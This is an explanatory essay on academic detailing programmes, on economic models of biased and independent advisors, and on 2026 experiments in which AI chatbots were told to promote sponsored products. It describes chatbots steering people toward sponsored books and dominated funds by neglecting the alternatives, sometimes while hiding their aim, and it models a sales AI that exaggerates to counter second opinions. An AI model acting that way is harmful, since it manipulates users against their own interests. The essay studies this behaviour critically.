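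NPS had trained more than 500 academic detailers since 1999, and they had made over 300,000 visits, or roughly 16,000 a year. If they made about that many in 2018, at least a third of the 24,000 doctors got no visit that year. Many of those doctors would have received something else, such as a report comparing their prescribing with their peers' or a form for auditing their own patients.

In Marquardt and Ryan's data, one company made 546,000 visits to American doctors about a single insulin, Tresiba, between its launch in 2016 and the end of 2019. That is more visits than NPS, Australia's large national service, made on all topics in two decades, though the comparison is unfair to NPS because the United States has over ten times as many people as Australia.

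Most American public programmes have each served a single payer's patients. Pennsylvania's service, run with Alosa Health, began as a contract with the state's Department of Aging. Its small team visited doctors whose patients were enrolled in the state's subsidised drug programme, according to Harvard Health. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care to veterans, has a nationwide programme that Rome and colleagues call sizeable. Their review of the evidence began as a quality improvement project for the department's health service.

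### What a visit has to save

We can roughly estimate how much a programme must save to cover its costs from a visitor's yearly cost, the number of visits and the number of patients whose treatment changes.

American companies spent $80,000 per sales representative. In the Netherlands, representatives of the drug company GSK saw seven or eight doctors a week, according to DutchNews' *Drugs firm GSK stops visiting Dutch family doctors* (2019). If an academic detailing visitor cost the same and saw as many doctors, 46 working weeks would allow about 345 visits at $232 each. At two visits per doctor a year, one visitor would cover about 172 doctors at $464 per doctor.

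Each doctor's prescribing must therefore save at least $464 for the programme to break even. Suppose a doctor has 100 patients for whom the decision arises, and the visits change prescribing by 4 percentage points. Four patients then get a different drug, and each change has to save $116. In general,

saving needed per changed patient = C ÷ (D × n × Δ)

where C is the visitor's yearly cost, D the number of doctors covered, n the number of relevant patients per doctor and Δ the change in prescribing. Here that is 80,000 ÷ (172.5 × 100 × 0.04), or about $116.

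The estimate of $80,000 per visitor is probably too low, because pharmacists may cost more than sales representatives and somebody has to review the evidence and prepare the material. At $160,000 per visitor, each change must save $232 to cover the cost. But each visitor may be able to see more doctors than the Dutch figure implies. With Farmaka's 270 doctors per visitor and the original $80,000, the cost falls to about $300 per doctor, or $74 per changed patient, although many of those Belgian doctors would not have had two visits a year.

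The choice of doctors and topics matters more than any of this. The first American trial found that heavy prescribers cut back by the same proportion as moderate ones, so visits to heavy prescribers save more. A visit to a doctor with 300 relevant patients would cover its cost if it saved only $39 on each of the 12 who changed. Moving a patient from an expensive new brand to an old generic could easily save $116 a year, but moving one from one cheap anti-inflammatory to another, as Farmaka advised, would not. A visit giving that advice is worth its cost only if the health gained from fewer side effects is worth $116 per changed patient.

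The example also assumes that the effect lasts one year. The required yearly saving would halve if doctors kept to the new habit for two years without another visit, and double if the effect wore off after six months.

### Who pays and who saves

A company gets the extra revenue from the sales visits it pays for, but the savings from independent visits can go to someone other than the funder.

Some programmes avoid this problem. Pennsylvania paid for both the visits and part of the drugs, and the Department of Veterans Affairs employs its own doctors and buys their patients' medicines. Australia's federal government funded NPS under contracts that required yearly savings in federal spending on drugs and tests. In Belgium, however, the medicines agency paid for Farmaka, while the health insurance system would have kept the savings from cheaper prescriptions.

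Weekes and colleagues put NPS's total savings at A$1,097 million over 20 years, all but A$98 million of it on drugs. That averages about A$55 million a year. Federal funding was A$25 million a year by the end, according to the limbic, an Australian medical news site. If funding had been at that level throughout, the government would have saved a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent, about the same return as the 2001 estimate for American sales visits.

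The Australian figure deserves some caution, because NPS calculated the savings itself and its contracts depended on them. It used time series methods, which compare prescribing after a programme with the earlier trend, so a new guideline or a safety scare at the same time could inflate the result. The total also covers everything NPS did, so it doesn't show how much the visits alone saved. But on the same assumption about funding, the government would have lost money only if the true savings were less than half the reported figure.

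Public funding removes the commercial motive, but a funder that wants savings may still influence which topics a programme picks. NPS counted savings only from programmes that aimed to reduce the use of drugs or tests. It also ran other programmes, including one in 2011 that encouraged doctors to prescribe more of certain heart failure drugs. Unplanned hospital admissions fell afterwards, but a programme like that added nothing to the drug savings NPS had to show under its contracts.

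An AI advisor for shoppers would be harder to finance this way. If it talks someone out of buying an overpriced kettle, the savings go to the shopper rather than to a public budget. The Australian argument for funding is stronger for products the state already helps pay for, such as medicines or subsidised health insurance.

### How NPS lost its funding

The Australian government removed NPS's funding in its March 2022 budget, even though NPS had reported savings of this size. Attwooll (2022) writes in *Health Minister confirms NPS MedicineWise cuts* that the government did not announce the cut. After the government lost the May election, the new health minister, Mark Butler, ordered a rapid review by the consultancy Deloitte and then kept the decision. Federal money had made up the overwhelming majority of NPS's budget, so the company closed at the end of 2022.

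The government presented the change as a redesign. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, a government-owned body, took over responsibility for overseeing the safe use of medicines, along with NPS's website and its database of prescribing in general practice. The education programmes for doctors and the public did not transfer. According to the Australian Medical Association's notice *NPS MedicineWise Programs and Services Transition*, they would move to "contestable funding", for which organisations compete.

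It is unclear why the government preferred this arrangement. An earlier review by Lloyd Sansom for the health department had largely supported NPS's work. The government could reasonably have thought that several competing providers would be cheaper or better than one established organisation, and total funding for the field was due to rise in the first year. However, NPS MedicineWise objected that much of the increase would pay for the transition. Closing a visiting service also means losing staff who know the doctors and have spent years gaining access to them.

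Farmaka was still publishing its guide to medicines for older people in 2016, when BCFI, Belgium's drug information centre, called it a sister organisation. BCFI now lists the guide among its own publications, so some of Farmaka's work has moved there. This doesn't establish when Farmaka's visits ended or whether they ended because it lost funding.

### Limits that would remain if visits were free

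Labour costs were a large part of why these programmes stayed small. At the Dutch rate of 345 visits per visitor a year, it would take about 140 full-time visitors to see each of NPS's 24,000 doctors twice a year. Each visitor needs training and then has to learn new material for every topic. Farmaka's visitors chose three topics a year, and NPS started in 1999 with two, respiratory infections and chronic lung disease. Doctors make decisions about hundreds of other things, and companies may be promoting products for many of them.

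Repeat visits also take staff time. Drug companies can afford to return to the same doctors year after year, and Marquardt and Ryan found that, for nearly every drug they studied, the effect of visits on whether doctors prescribed it grew in the years after its launch. An independent programme that returns as often has to drop other doctors or topics.

If each conversation cost almost nothing, as it might with an AI, these limits would mostly disappear. The advisor could talk to every doctor as often as they wanted and take questions on any drug. Someone would still have to review the evidence and keep it up to date, but the cost of that work depends on the number of topics rather than the number of doctors, so it would be small per person in a large country.

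Even a free visit takes 20 minutes of a doctor's time, and about a quarter of the Belgian practices due for one in the 2013 trial never had it. Drug companies face the same difficulty despite their budgets. GSK stopped visiting Dutch family doctors in 2019 because, its Dutch director said, society had become more negative about the industry and the visits no longer worked. The family doctors' association had been advising its members to refuse such visits, and DutchNews reports that it welcomed GSK's decision. Doctors may be friendlier to an independent visitor, but their time is just as limited. They can more easily find time for an AI because they can consult it when they have a question, but it then reaches only the doctors who ask.

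An AI could have information on every drug, but the limit on topics would also partly remain, because a doctor can absorb only a few new recommendations at once. Academic detailers limit each visit to a few messages for this reason.

Low cost doesn't protect an advisor from losing its public funding either. The Dutch drug bulletin Ge-Bu had given doctors and pharmacists independent information for about sixty years. It had no visitors to pay, and its government subsidy in 2024 was €785,112, about a twentieth of what Australia had been spending on NPS each year. The government ended the subsidy from January 2026. It told parliament, in a letter published in Officiële bekendmakingen, the official publications archive, that the bulletin's relevance was no longer in proportion to the money. The board then decided to close the bulletin. Skipr, a Dutch health care news site, quotes the doctors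 and pharmacists behind it as warning that their colleagues would now depend even more on one-sided information from drug companies.

Like Ge-Bu, a publicly funded AI advisor would cost little per person served, but a minister could still decide that too few people used it to justify the expense. A company has no such reason to cut its sales AI as long as the AI brings in more than it costs.

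## Models of a biased advisor facing an independent one

Trials of academic detailing were too small and too short to show how drug companies would respond to a permanent rival. Economists have studied the problem with models in which each advisor takes the other into account when choosing what to say. In these models, whether a second advisor helps depends mostly on how suspicious the listener is, whether the advisors can lie, and how well the biased advisor can predict what the second one will say.

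### Sceptical buyers and competing sellers

In the simplest of these models, the seller can withhold information but cannot lie. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, calls these persuasion games, in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence their actions.

Suppose a laboratory has rated a kettle on a scale of 1 to 5, and the seller's chatbot can either show the rating or leave it out. A sceptical buyer can work out a missing rating without help. A seller with a 5 would show it, so a missing rating is 4 at best. A seller with a 4 would therefore show it too, and the same reasoning continues down the scale until the buyer concludes that a missing rating is a 1. Milgrom and Roberts (1985, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*) found that competition between sellers may be unnecessary when the buyer is this sophisticated. But the buyer must know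 that the rating exists, that the seller has it, and what the seller wants.

Few people seem to treat a chatbot this way. In the book experiment, most people the chatbot tried to persuade noticed no bias, and someone who doesn't suspect bias won't draw conclusions from what a chatbot leaves out. A trusting buyer might assume that a kettle with no rating shown is average, a 3, in which case the seller will hide a rating of 1 or 2.

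A second seller may not help a trusting buyer, because it will hide its own bad ratings too. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is generally not enough for unsophisticated buyers, but that it can be if the advisors' interests are sufficiently opposed. Someone who gains when the buyer walks away will disclose a rating of 1 or 2, and the seller will disclose a 4 or 5, so the buyer reaches the right belief without being suspicious of either. A counter-advisor can take the opponent's role only if it can get the rating, so it can't reveal a seller's unpublished return rates.

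*Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) shows that buyers can do worse when they know what the seller stands to gain. In this model, the seller discloses facts selectively to steer buyers toward more profitable products. If buyers can see the profit on each product, steering no longer works, and the seller may stop disclosing.

### Evidence designed to persuade

Sellers can also choose what evidence to produce. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced the standard model of this, Bayesian persuasion, in 2011. In their model, the seller commits to a test before knowing the result, and the buyer interprets the result correctly.

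Suppose 20 of every 100 laptops would suit a buyer, who buys only if the chance of a good match is at least one half. Without more information, the buyer buys nothing. The seller designs a test that all 20 suitable laptops pass, along with 20 of the 80 unsuitable ones. A laptop that passes has a 50% chance of being a good match, so the buyer will accept any of the 40 that pass. Half of those are unsuitable, even though the seller has not lied and the buyer has not misunderstood the test.

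Gentzkow and Kamenica studied several senders at once and, according to *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), identified conditions under which competing senders reveal at least as much as colluding ones. Their model gives senders a lot of freedom, such as letting them make their evidence depend on one another's, so the 2026 paper treats broad claims about the benefits of competition with caution.

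Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, compared one sender with two in a laboratory. The single sender used a noisy test, much as the theory predicts, and the receiver followed its suggestions. Two competing senders revealed more information in total. They disclosed their evidence publicly and in turn, so the second could respond to the first. A sales chatbot, by contrast, talks to each customer privately, and a second-opinion service can't respond to a pitch it hasn't seen.

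### Advisors with opposite biases

People cannot verify much of what a sales chatbot tells them. *A model of expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, covers advice of this kind from experts who know everything relevant but want to pull the decision maker in a particular direction. A single expert withholds a lot of what they know. With two experts, consulting both never helps if they lean the same way but always helps if they lean in opposite directions. In the second case, a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

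A shopper gains little by checking one seller-funded assistant against another if both favour the more expensive product. A fully informed, unbiased advisor would be better than any debate, since the shopper could simply follow its advice. But the shopper may not know which advisor is unbiased, and the unbiased one may know less than the seller.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) extends this line of work to conversations with several AIs, none of which shares the user's goals. In one example, a doctor consults AIs sponsored by different drug companies. Each AI gives weight to the patient's welfare but also favours its sponsor's drug.

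Collina and colleagues prove that competition among AIs can serve a user about as well as one perfectly aligned AI would, when some weighted average of the AIs' goals comes close to the user's. Suppose drugs A, B and C are worth 6, 5 and 3 points to a patient, and each drug's maker has an AI that adds 4 points to its own drug. Each AI then ranks its sponsor's drug first, but averaging the three AIs' scores adds the same 1⅓ points to every drug, so the average scores rank the drugs correctly.

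The example assumes that every relevant drug has a company behind it. If a fourth option, such as an old generic or a walking programme, has no sponsor and is worth 7 points, it is the best choice. But it gets no bonus, so an equal average of the three AIs' scores puts drug A first with 7⅓. Some unequal weightings would put the fourth option first, but none would match the patient's values, because the sponsored drugs' weighted bonuses always add up to 4 points. Adding an independent advisor solves this, because its scores contain no bonus.

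Collina and colleagues also tested how easily a group of AIs meets their condition. They had a language model reword one prompt 100 times and used the versions to judge ethical scenarios and films. The best mixture of these versions matched the original judgements much better than any single version did. Errors from random rewording tend to cancel out, but biases from commercial incentives may not, since nearly every seller wants people to buy something.

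The main theorem also assumes the user knows how each AI will behave and responds in the best possible way. In another version, the user tests all the AIs, then relies on whichever gives the best results. That is possible for a hospital about to sign a contract, but not for a person buying one kettle.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) reaches a similarly hopeful result for personalised AIs, whose providers must reveal everything to win the user. *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure* gives more reason for caution about uneven competition. In its model, firms use personal data to choose which facts to show each person, and a law requiring consent for such data helps people only if competition is weak or uneven, people are unwary, and firms can charge them different prices. A small public advisor facing a large seller would be uneven competition.

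### A persuader that expects a second opinion

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an advisor who knows that people may also ask an AI. They mainly had in mind an employer's software or a human expert whose advice staff check against ChatGPT. But the advisor can have any target, including a commercial one, so the model also fits a sales AI facing an independent one.

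The decision is a number, such as how much to spend on a laptop. The buyer starts with an estimate m and gets a recommendation s from the sales AI. With probability p, the buyer also gets a recommendation c from the counter-advisor. The final decision is a weighted average:

without the second opinion: (m + a·s) ÷ (1 + a)

with the second opinion: (m + a·s + b·c) ÷ (1 + a + b)

Here a is the buyer's trust in the sales AI and b is the buyer's trust in the counter-advisor, both relative to a weight of 1 on the buyer's own estimate. The relative trust t = b ÷ (1 + a) matters most. It compares the counter-advisor's weight with the combined weight of the sales AI and the buyer's own estimate.

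The sales AI wants the decision to land on a target g, and it minimises the average squared miss. It knows p, m, a and b. It also knows c, because its operator can put the same question to the public advisor. Its best recommendation is

s = g + (g − m) ÷ a + Δ(g − c)

where Δ = (1 + 1/a) × pt ÷ ((1−p)(1+t)² + p). The second term corrects for the buyer's starting estimate. The third is strategic counteraction: the sales AI exaggerates in the opposite direction from the counter-advisor, and does so more as more people consult it. The average squared miss that remains is

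loss = p(1−p)t² ÷ ((1−p)(1+t)² + p) × (g − c)²

In one example, a buyer expects to spend $900, a counter-advisor also recommends $900, and a sales AI's target is for the buyer to spend $1,200. The buyer trusts both advisors equally, and each as much as their own estimate, so a = b = 1 and t = 0.5.

Suppose a sales AI aims to get each buyer to spend $1,200. With no counter-advisor, it recommends $1,500, and the buyer averages this with their own figure of $900 and spends $1,200. If every buyer also consults a counter-advisor, which recommends $900, and the sales AI doesn't adjust, each buyer averages the three figures and spends $1,100. This is $100 below the target, a third of the $300 gap between the target and the independent advice, so the offset is one third. But if the sales AI anticipates the second opinion, it recommends $1,800, which brings the average back to $1,200 and reduces the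 offset to zero.

| Share who consult (p) | Sales AI recommends | Spending without second opinion | Spending with it | Average spending | Loss ÷ squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,500 | $1,200 | – | $1,200 | 0 |
| 0.5 | $1,592 | $1,246 | $1,131 | $1,188 | 0.038 |
| 0.6 | $1,620 | $1,260 | $1,140 | $1,188 | 0.040 |
| 0.9 | $1,740 | $1,320 | $1,180 | $1,194 | 0.020 |
| 1 | $1,800 | – | $1,200 | $1,200 | 0 |

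The sales AI does worst when 60% of buyers consult the counter-advisor, because it must give the same recommendation to two groups that use it differently. It overshoots its target by $60 with buyers who don't consult the counter-advisor and undershoots by $60 with those who do. When every buyer consults the counter-advisor, the sales AI faces only one group and can hit its target exactly. In this model, a predictable counter-advisor therefore gives no protection when everyone uses it.

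Average spending falls most when 60% of buyers consult the counter-advisor, but only by $12, or 4% of the $300 shift. An independent advisor could also harm people who don't consult it. At the 60% rate, buyers who consult the counter-advisor spend $60 less than they would without it, while the others spend $60 more because the sales AI now exaggerates to everyone. When 90% consult it, the rest spend $120 more.

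The sales AI would do better still if it could tell the two groups apart. It could then recommend $1,500 to those who don't check and $1,800 to those who do, and everyone would spend $1,200. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might be able to guess which group someone is in.

### Assumptions behind the result

The most doubtful assumption is that buyers treat slanted recommendations as honest estimates with some random error, and give them the same weight however extreme they are. If the buyer trusted the counter-advisor ten times as much as the sales AI, the sales AI would have to recommend $4,500 to get someone with $900 in mind to spend $1,200. Most people would stop listening to advice that extreme. A sceptical buyer who knew that the sales AI always aims for $1,200 would ignore it and spend $900.

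The basic model also has no penalty for exaggeration. Liu and Sinchaisri then add one that grows with the square of the recommendation's distance from a benchmark. It could represent lost reputation or the effort of changing the advice. If the benchmark is $1,500 and everyone consults the counter-advisor, a penalty that holds the sales AI's recommendation to $1,650, halfway between $1,500 and $1,800, leads the buyer to spend $1,150. The offset is then one sixth. If the penalty is large enough to keep the recommendation at $1,500, the offset returns to one third. Universal use of the counter-advisor therefore does protect buyers if the seller is penalized for exaggerating.

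A seller that can't exaggerate may instead try to become more trusted, for instance by paying for a certification or explaining its advice. Suppose the sales AI must recommend its actual target of $1,200. A buyer who consults both advisors spends $1,000 if a, the buyer's trust in the sales AI, is 1, but $1,080 if the seller can raise it to 3. Drug representatives' gifts and friendly manner plausibly built trust in much the same way.

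The remaining assumption is that the sales AI can predict the counter-advisor perfectly. When it can predict only part of the advice, it counteracts that part, and its loss grows by

p × (b ÷ (1 + a + b))² × the variance of the part it can't predict

In the laptop example, suppose everyone consults a counter-advisor whose recommendations vary around $900 with a standard deviation of $150, while the sales AI still recommends $1,800. Buyers' spending now varies around $1,200 with a standard deviation of $50. This variation is inconvenient for the seller, but average spending is unchanged, so random variation alone doesn't protect the average buyer. An advisor designed to be hard to predict would also have to recommend less, on average, than the seller expects.

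Personal knowledge may help more. Buyers give the counter-advisor more weight if they believe that it understands their circumstances and the sales AI doesn't. If half of the uncertainty in the laptop decision is about the buyer's own needs, relative trust rises from 0.5 to 0.83. When 60% of buyers consult the counter-advisor, the seller's loss then more than doubles, from 0.040 to 0.086 of the squared gap, but it is still zero when all buyers do. However, the seller often knows more about the buyer, as Amazon does from its customers' purchase histories.

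Many purchases also don't involve a number that a seller can inflate. A chatbot that already praises one novel as strongly as it plausibly can can't do much to strengthen its praise in response to a second opinion, so a counter-advisor would probably do better against it than the laptop example suggests.

### The forecasting experiment

Liu and Sinchaisri tested parts of the model on 69 people who took part as a university course assignment. Participants played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. In each of 32 rounds, they made a forecast, could receive advice and then made a final forecast. The advice was labelled "enterprise AI", "personal AI" or "human expert", but the researchers had written all of it beforehand.

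Participants combined advice roughly as the model assumes. When they saw both AIs' recommendations, they gave an average weight of 0.35 to their own forecast, 0.37 to the enterprise AI's and 0.28 to the personal AI's in their final forecast. That implies a relative trust, t, of 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.60, so the value of 0.5 in the laptop example is realistic for this setting. With t at 0.39, the seller's loss would peak at about 0.027 times the squared gap.

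Participants consulted the personal AI much less often when doing so took a little effort. In some rounds, they had to type a code within ten seconds to see its advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 30% with a ten-character code. The longer codes always came later in the game, so fatigue or the particular tasks may explain some of the drop. Of the 69 participants, 20 never obtained the advice in the ten rounds with a code, and three always did. Such stable habits would make it easier for a seller to guess who checks the personal AI's advice.

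The last part of the experiment tested counteraction. In some rounds, the enterprise AI's recommendation was wrong by as much as the personal AI's but in the opposite direction, so the average of the two was the true answer. Participants' final forecasts missed by 24.9 on average in these rounds, compared with 30.3 when the enterprise AI's advice was unadjusted. The 95% interval for the difference of 5.5 runs from 15.4 in favour of counteraction to 4.5 against it, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants who held on to their own first forecast, or trusted one AI more than the other, undid some of the correction.

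A seller would face the same difficulty, since it can't know each buyer's weights exactly. But the enterprise AI in this experiment steered participants towards the truth, and they earned points for reaching it. No participant met an advisor that exaggerated to sell something, so the experiment can't show whether buyers would follow such advice, or how soon they would stop trusting it.

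## Experiments with AI told to sell

Liu and Sinchaisri's advisors had nothing to sell, but in several other experiments from 2026, researchers told an AI to promote a product or a cause and measured how much it influenced people. The results show roughly how much influence an independent advisor would have to offset.

### Choosing a book

The e-book experiment comes closest to ordinary online shopping. Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to pick a book to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software chose one book in five at random to be "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. One group used a search page. The other four groups used a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

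| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
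| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The detection score is the share of sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised the share of them who chose a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points compared with the neutral chatbot. The effect didn't differ significantly among the five models, so it doesn't depend on one company's product.

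Labels and a warning reduced the share by 5.7 points, an offset of 17% (5.7 ÷ 34.4). Salvi and colleagues could not distinguish this reduction from chance, but they had designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points. Their standard errors are consistent with a true reduction of up to about 12 points, or an offset of roughly a third. The comparison is also a little less reliable than one within a single trial, because they tested the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, on newly recruited people.

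When the chatbot persuaded without labels or concealment, 22% of participants noticed bias, and 80% of the books they named as promoted were ones it was promoting. A counter-advisor may need to do more than make people suspicious, because more than half of participants still chose a sponsored book when the labels and warning gave them a reason for suspicion in advance.

When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its aim, it was less effective but still beat the neutral chatbot by 13.8 points, and the detection score fell by about half. A company worried about its reputation might well prefer this version.

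The chatbots sold sponsored books largely by neglecting the alternatives. They hedged or added caveats about unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often, and their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. They rarely made things up. People were more likely to end up with a sponsored book when the chatbot hedged more about the alternatives and described them more flatly. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. But if these tactics do affect what people choose, a counter-advisor would need to make the case for the books the chatbot neglected, because fact-checking claims about the promoted book would turn up little to correct.

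Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that persuaded participants were really convinced, since they valued their choice as much as anyone else did. But about two thirds of participants preferred $1 to their book, though the books' average price was $7.40. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money. People who care this little about which book they get are probably easy to steer, and persuasion may have a smaller effect on a purchase that matters to them.

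The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Most people stayed with a choice they now knew the chatbot had pushed. Advice from a counter-advisor may come too late if people get it only after they decide.

Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere and barred them from using other AI tools. These restrictions make the result suitable for calculating offset, but it probably overstates the same chatbot's effect on shoppers who compare sources.

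### Choosing a fund

The e-book experiment can't show that anyone lost out, because a persuaded reader may enjoy the sponsored book just as much. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) used a choice with a right answer, between two investment funds. One fund was a dominated option, meaning it left the buyer worse off than the other whatever happened in the market.

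Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units per period to invest. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. For an investment of x per period,

payout = (x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × index growth

Index growth is the same for both funds, so only the fees matter. For someone who invests 50 units, the first fund leaves 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 and the second leaves 44 × 0.97 = 42.7, before growth. For someone who invests 90, the figures are 80.1 and 81.5. The second fund becomes the better choice above about 67 units, which few people would notice without doing the arithmetic.

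The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, which picked the better fund in 99% of 1,000 test cases when asked neutrally. In the experiment, the researchers told it to promote one of the funds, chosen at random, but did not specify a sales technique. Other participants got advice from a person who earned £2.50 if the participant chose the promoted fund.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one |
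|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the participant's "bank", with its interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial advisor on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Both versions used the same model and fee information, and differed only in which fund they were instructed to promote.

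The people who did worst without help gained the most from good advice. Among those who invested 66 units or less, only 28% chose correctly without advice, compared with at least 74% when a chatbot promoted the better fund. Those who invested more chose correctly 88% of the time without advice, but less than half the time when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. They also had higher financial literacy on average, which evidently did not protect them. Some may have relied on a rule of thumb they couldn't justify, choosing the fund with the lower percentage fee, which happens to be right for large amounts. A chatbot could easily talk them out of such a rule.

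These results are encouraging for a counter-advisor, because an AI that recommends the right product is nearly as persuasive as one that recommends the wrong one. Nobody in the experiment heard from both, but if the two effects added up, someone who did would choose the better fund about 58% of the time (63.7 − 29.3 + 23.6). The counter-advisor would then offset about 80% of the other AI's effect, twice the top of the range suggested by the prescribing trials. This estimate assumes that everyone consults both advisors and that each is as persuasive alongside the other as it is alone.

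Disclosing the bank's interest made almost no difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, people who knew about the interest chose the better one 0.8 percentage points more often, with a standard error of 4 points. However, participants knew only that the bank would receive a bonus depending on their choice, not which fund would earn it. The labels in the e-book experiment named the promoted products and may have helped slightly more, though neither effect was statistically significant.

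People were also nearly as satisfied with bad advice as with good. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction with the chatbot without the bank's name was 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt an audit. This approach might catch some bad advisors, but a gap of a third of a point would be easy to miss.

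Participants had little reason to check the chatbot's sums, because the wrong fund would cost someone who invested everything only about 6 pence if the index grew at its average rate. A similar fee gap can cost a real saver far more, which might make people more careful. However, Greubel and colleagues cite research showing that investors also buy dominated funds with their own money.

### AI against expert persuaders

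Professional advisors who promoted the worse fund harmed investors almost as much as the chatbots did, and the difference was not statistically significant. But only 200 investors met a professional, so the comparison is imprecise. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people on a much larger scale, though on British political issues and charitable giving rather than products.

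Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. The AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters' results did not improve significantly after they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

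The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. It answered almost at once with about 294 words, whereas debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its checkable claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number correlated closely with how much people were persuaded. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

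A human counter-advisor who answers by text would therefore be at a serious disadvantage against a sales AI. An independent AI could write just as much, and restricting it to true claims would not make each claim less persuasive, but it would have fewer claims to choose from than a seller without that restriction. It might also have to exceed academic detailing's limit of a few messages per visit, and two AIs making 37 claims each could confuse a shopper more than they inform them.

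These results may not apply to Avorn's pharmacists, who met doctors in person, often more than once. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text conversations between strangers and note that people may respond differently to someone they know and trust.

The AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. In another experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

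Most of the change in political attitudes had faded by September 2026. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI or a canvasser about Save the Children no longer gave detectably more when they got a new £1 bonus.

Fading of the effect matters less to a seller than to an independent advisor. A sales chatbot's effect needs to last only until the customer pays, perhaps a minute later. Someone who consulted an independent advisor in spring may have lost most of the benefit by the time they buy in autumn. The effect lasted much longer in the Italian doctors who prescribed less of a new drug four years after a single meeting, perhaps because they made the same decision repeatedly. For occasional purchases, independent advice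 probably has to come just before the decision.

### Learning to distrust a bad advisor

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an assistant they keep using gives poor advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the AI was right every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured whether participants followed it in the fifth.

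When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned whether to trust the AI. They followed it 67% of the time if it had always been right, and only 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without the correct answers, they followed the always-wrong AI 48% of the time and the always-right one 38% of the time, so past errors did not make them less likely to follow it. Participants trusted the AI a lot at first and lost that trust only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

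The questions were hard, and in the first experiment the participants were all students. A shopper may know more about kettles than a student does about probability puzzles. But shoppers, like the participants, rarely find out whether they chose correctly. Someone who buys the sponsored novel doesn't read the one they would otherwise have bought, and a saver may not discover how much a fund's fees cost them for decades. Reviews and returns provide some feedback on products that break or disappoint, but little on whether a better one was available.

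An independent advisor could supply some of the missing feedback by comparing past purchases with the alternatives. In the experiment, four conversations in which people were shown the answers were enough to make them wary. A customer might need more, because a sales AI that gives honest advice most of the time and steers people only on its most profitable products would be harder to detect than one that is always wrong.

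### How little instruction a model needs

The chatbots in the book and fund experiments were clearly told to promote something. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what happens when the operator only encourages a model to favour sponsors. They had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants for simulated customers. In the basic test, a model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

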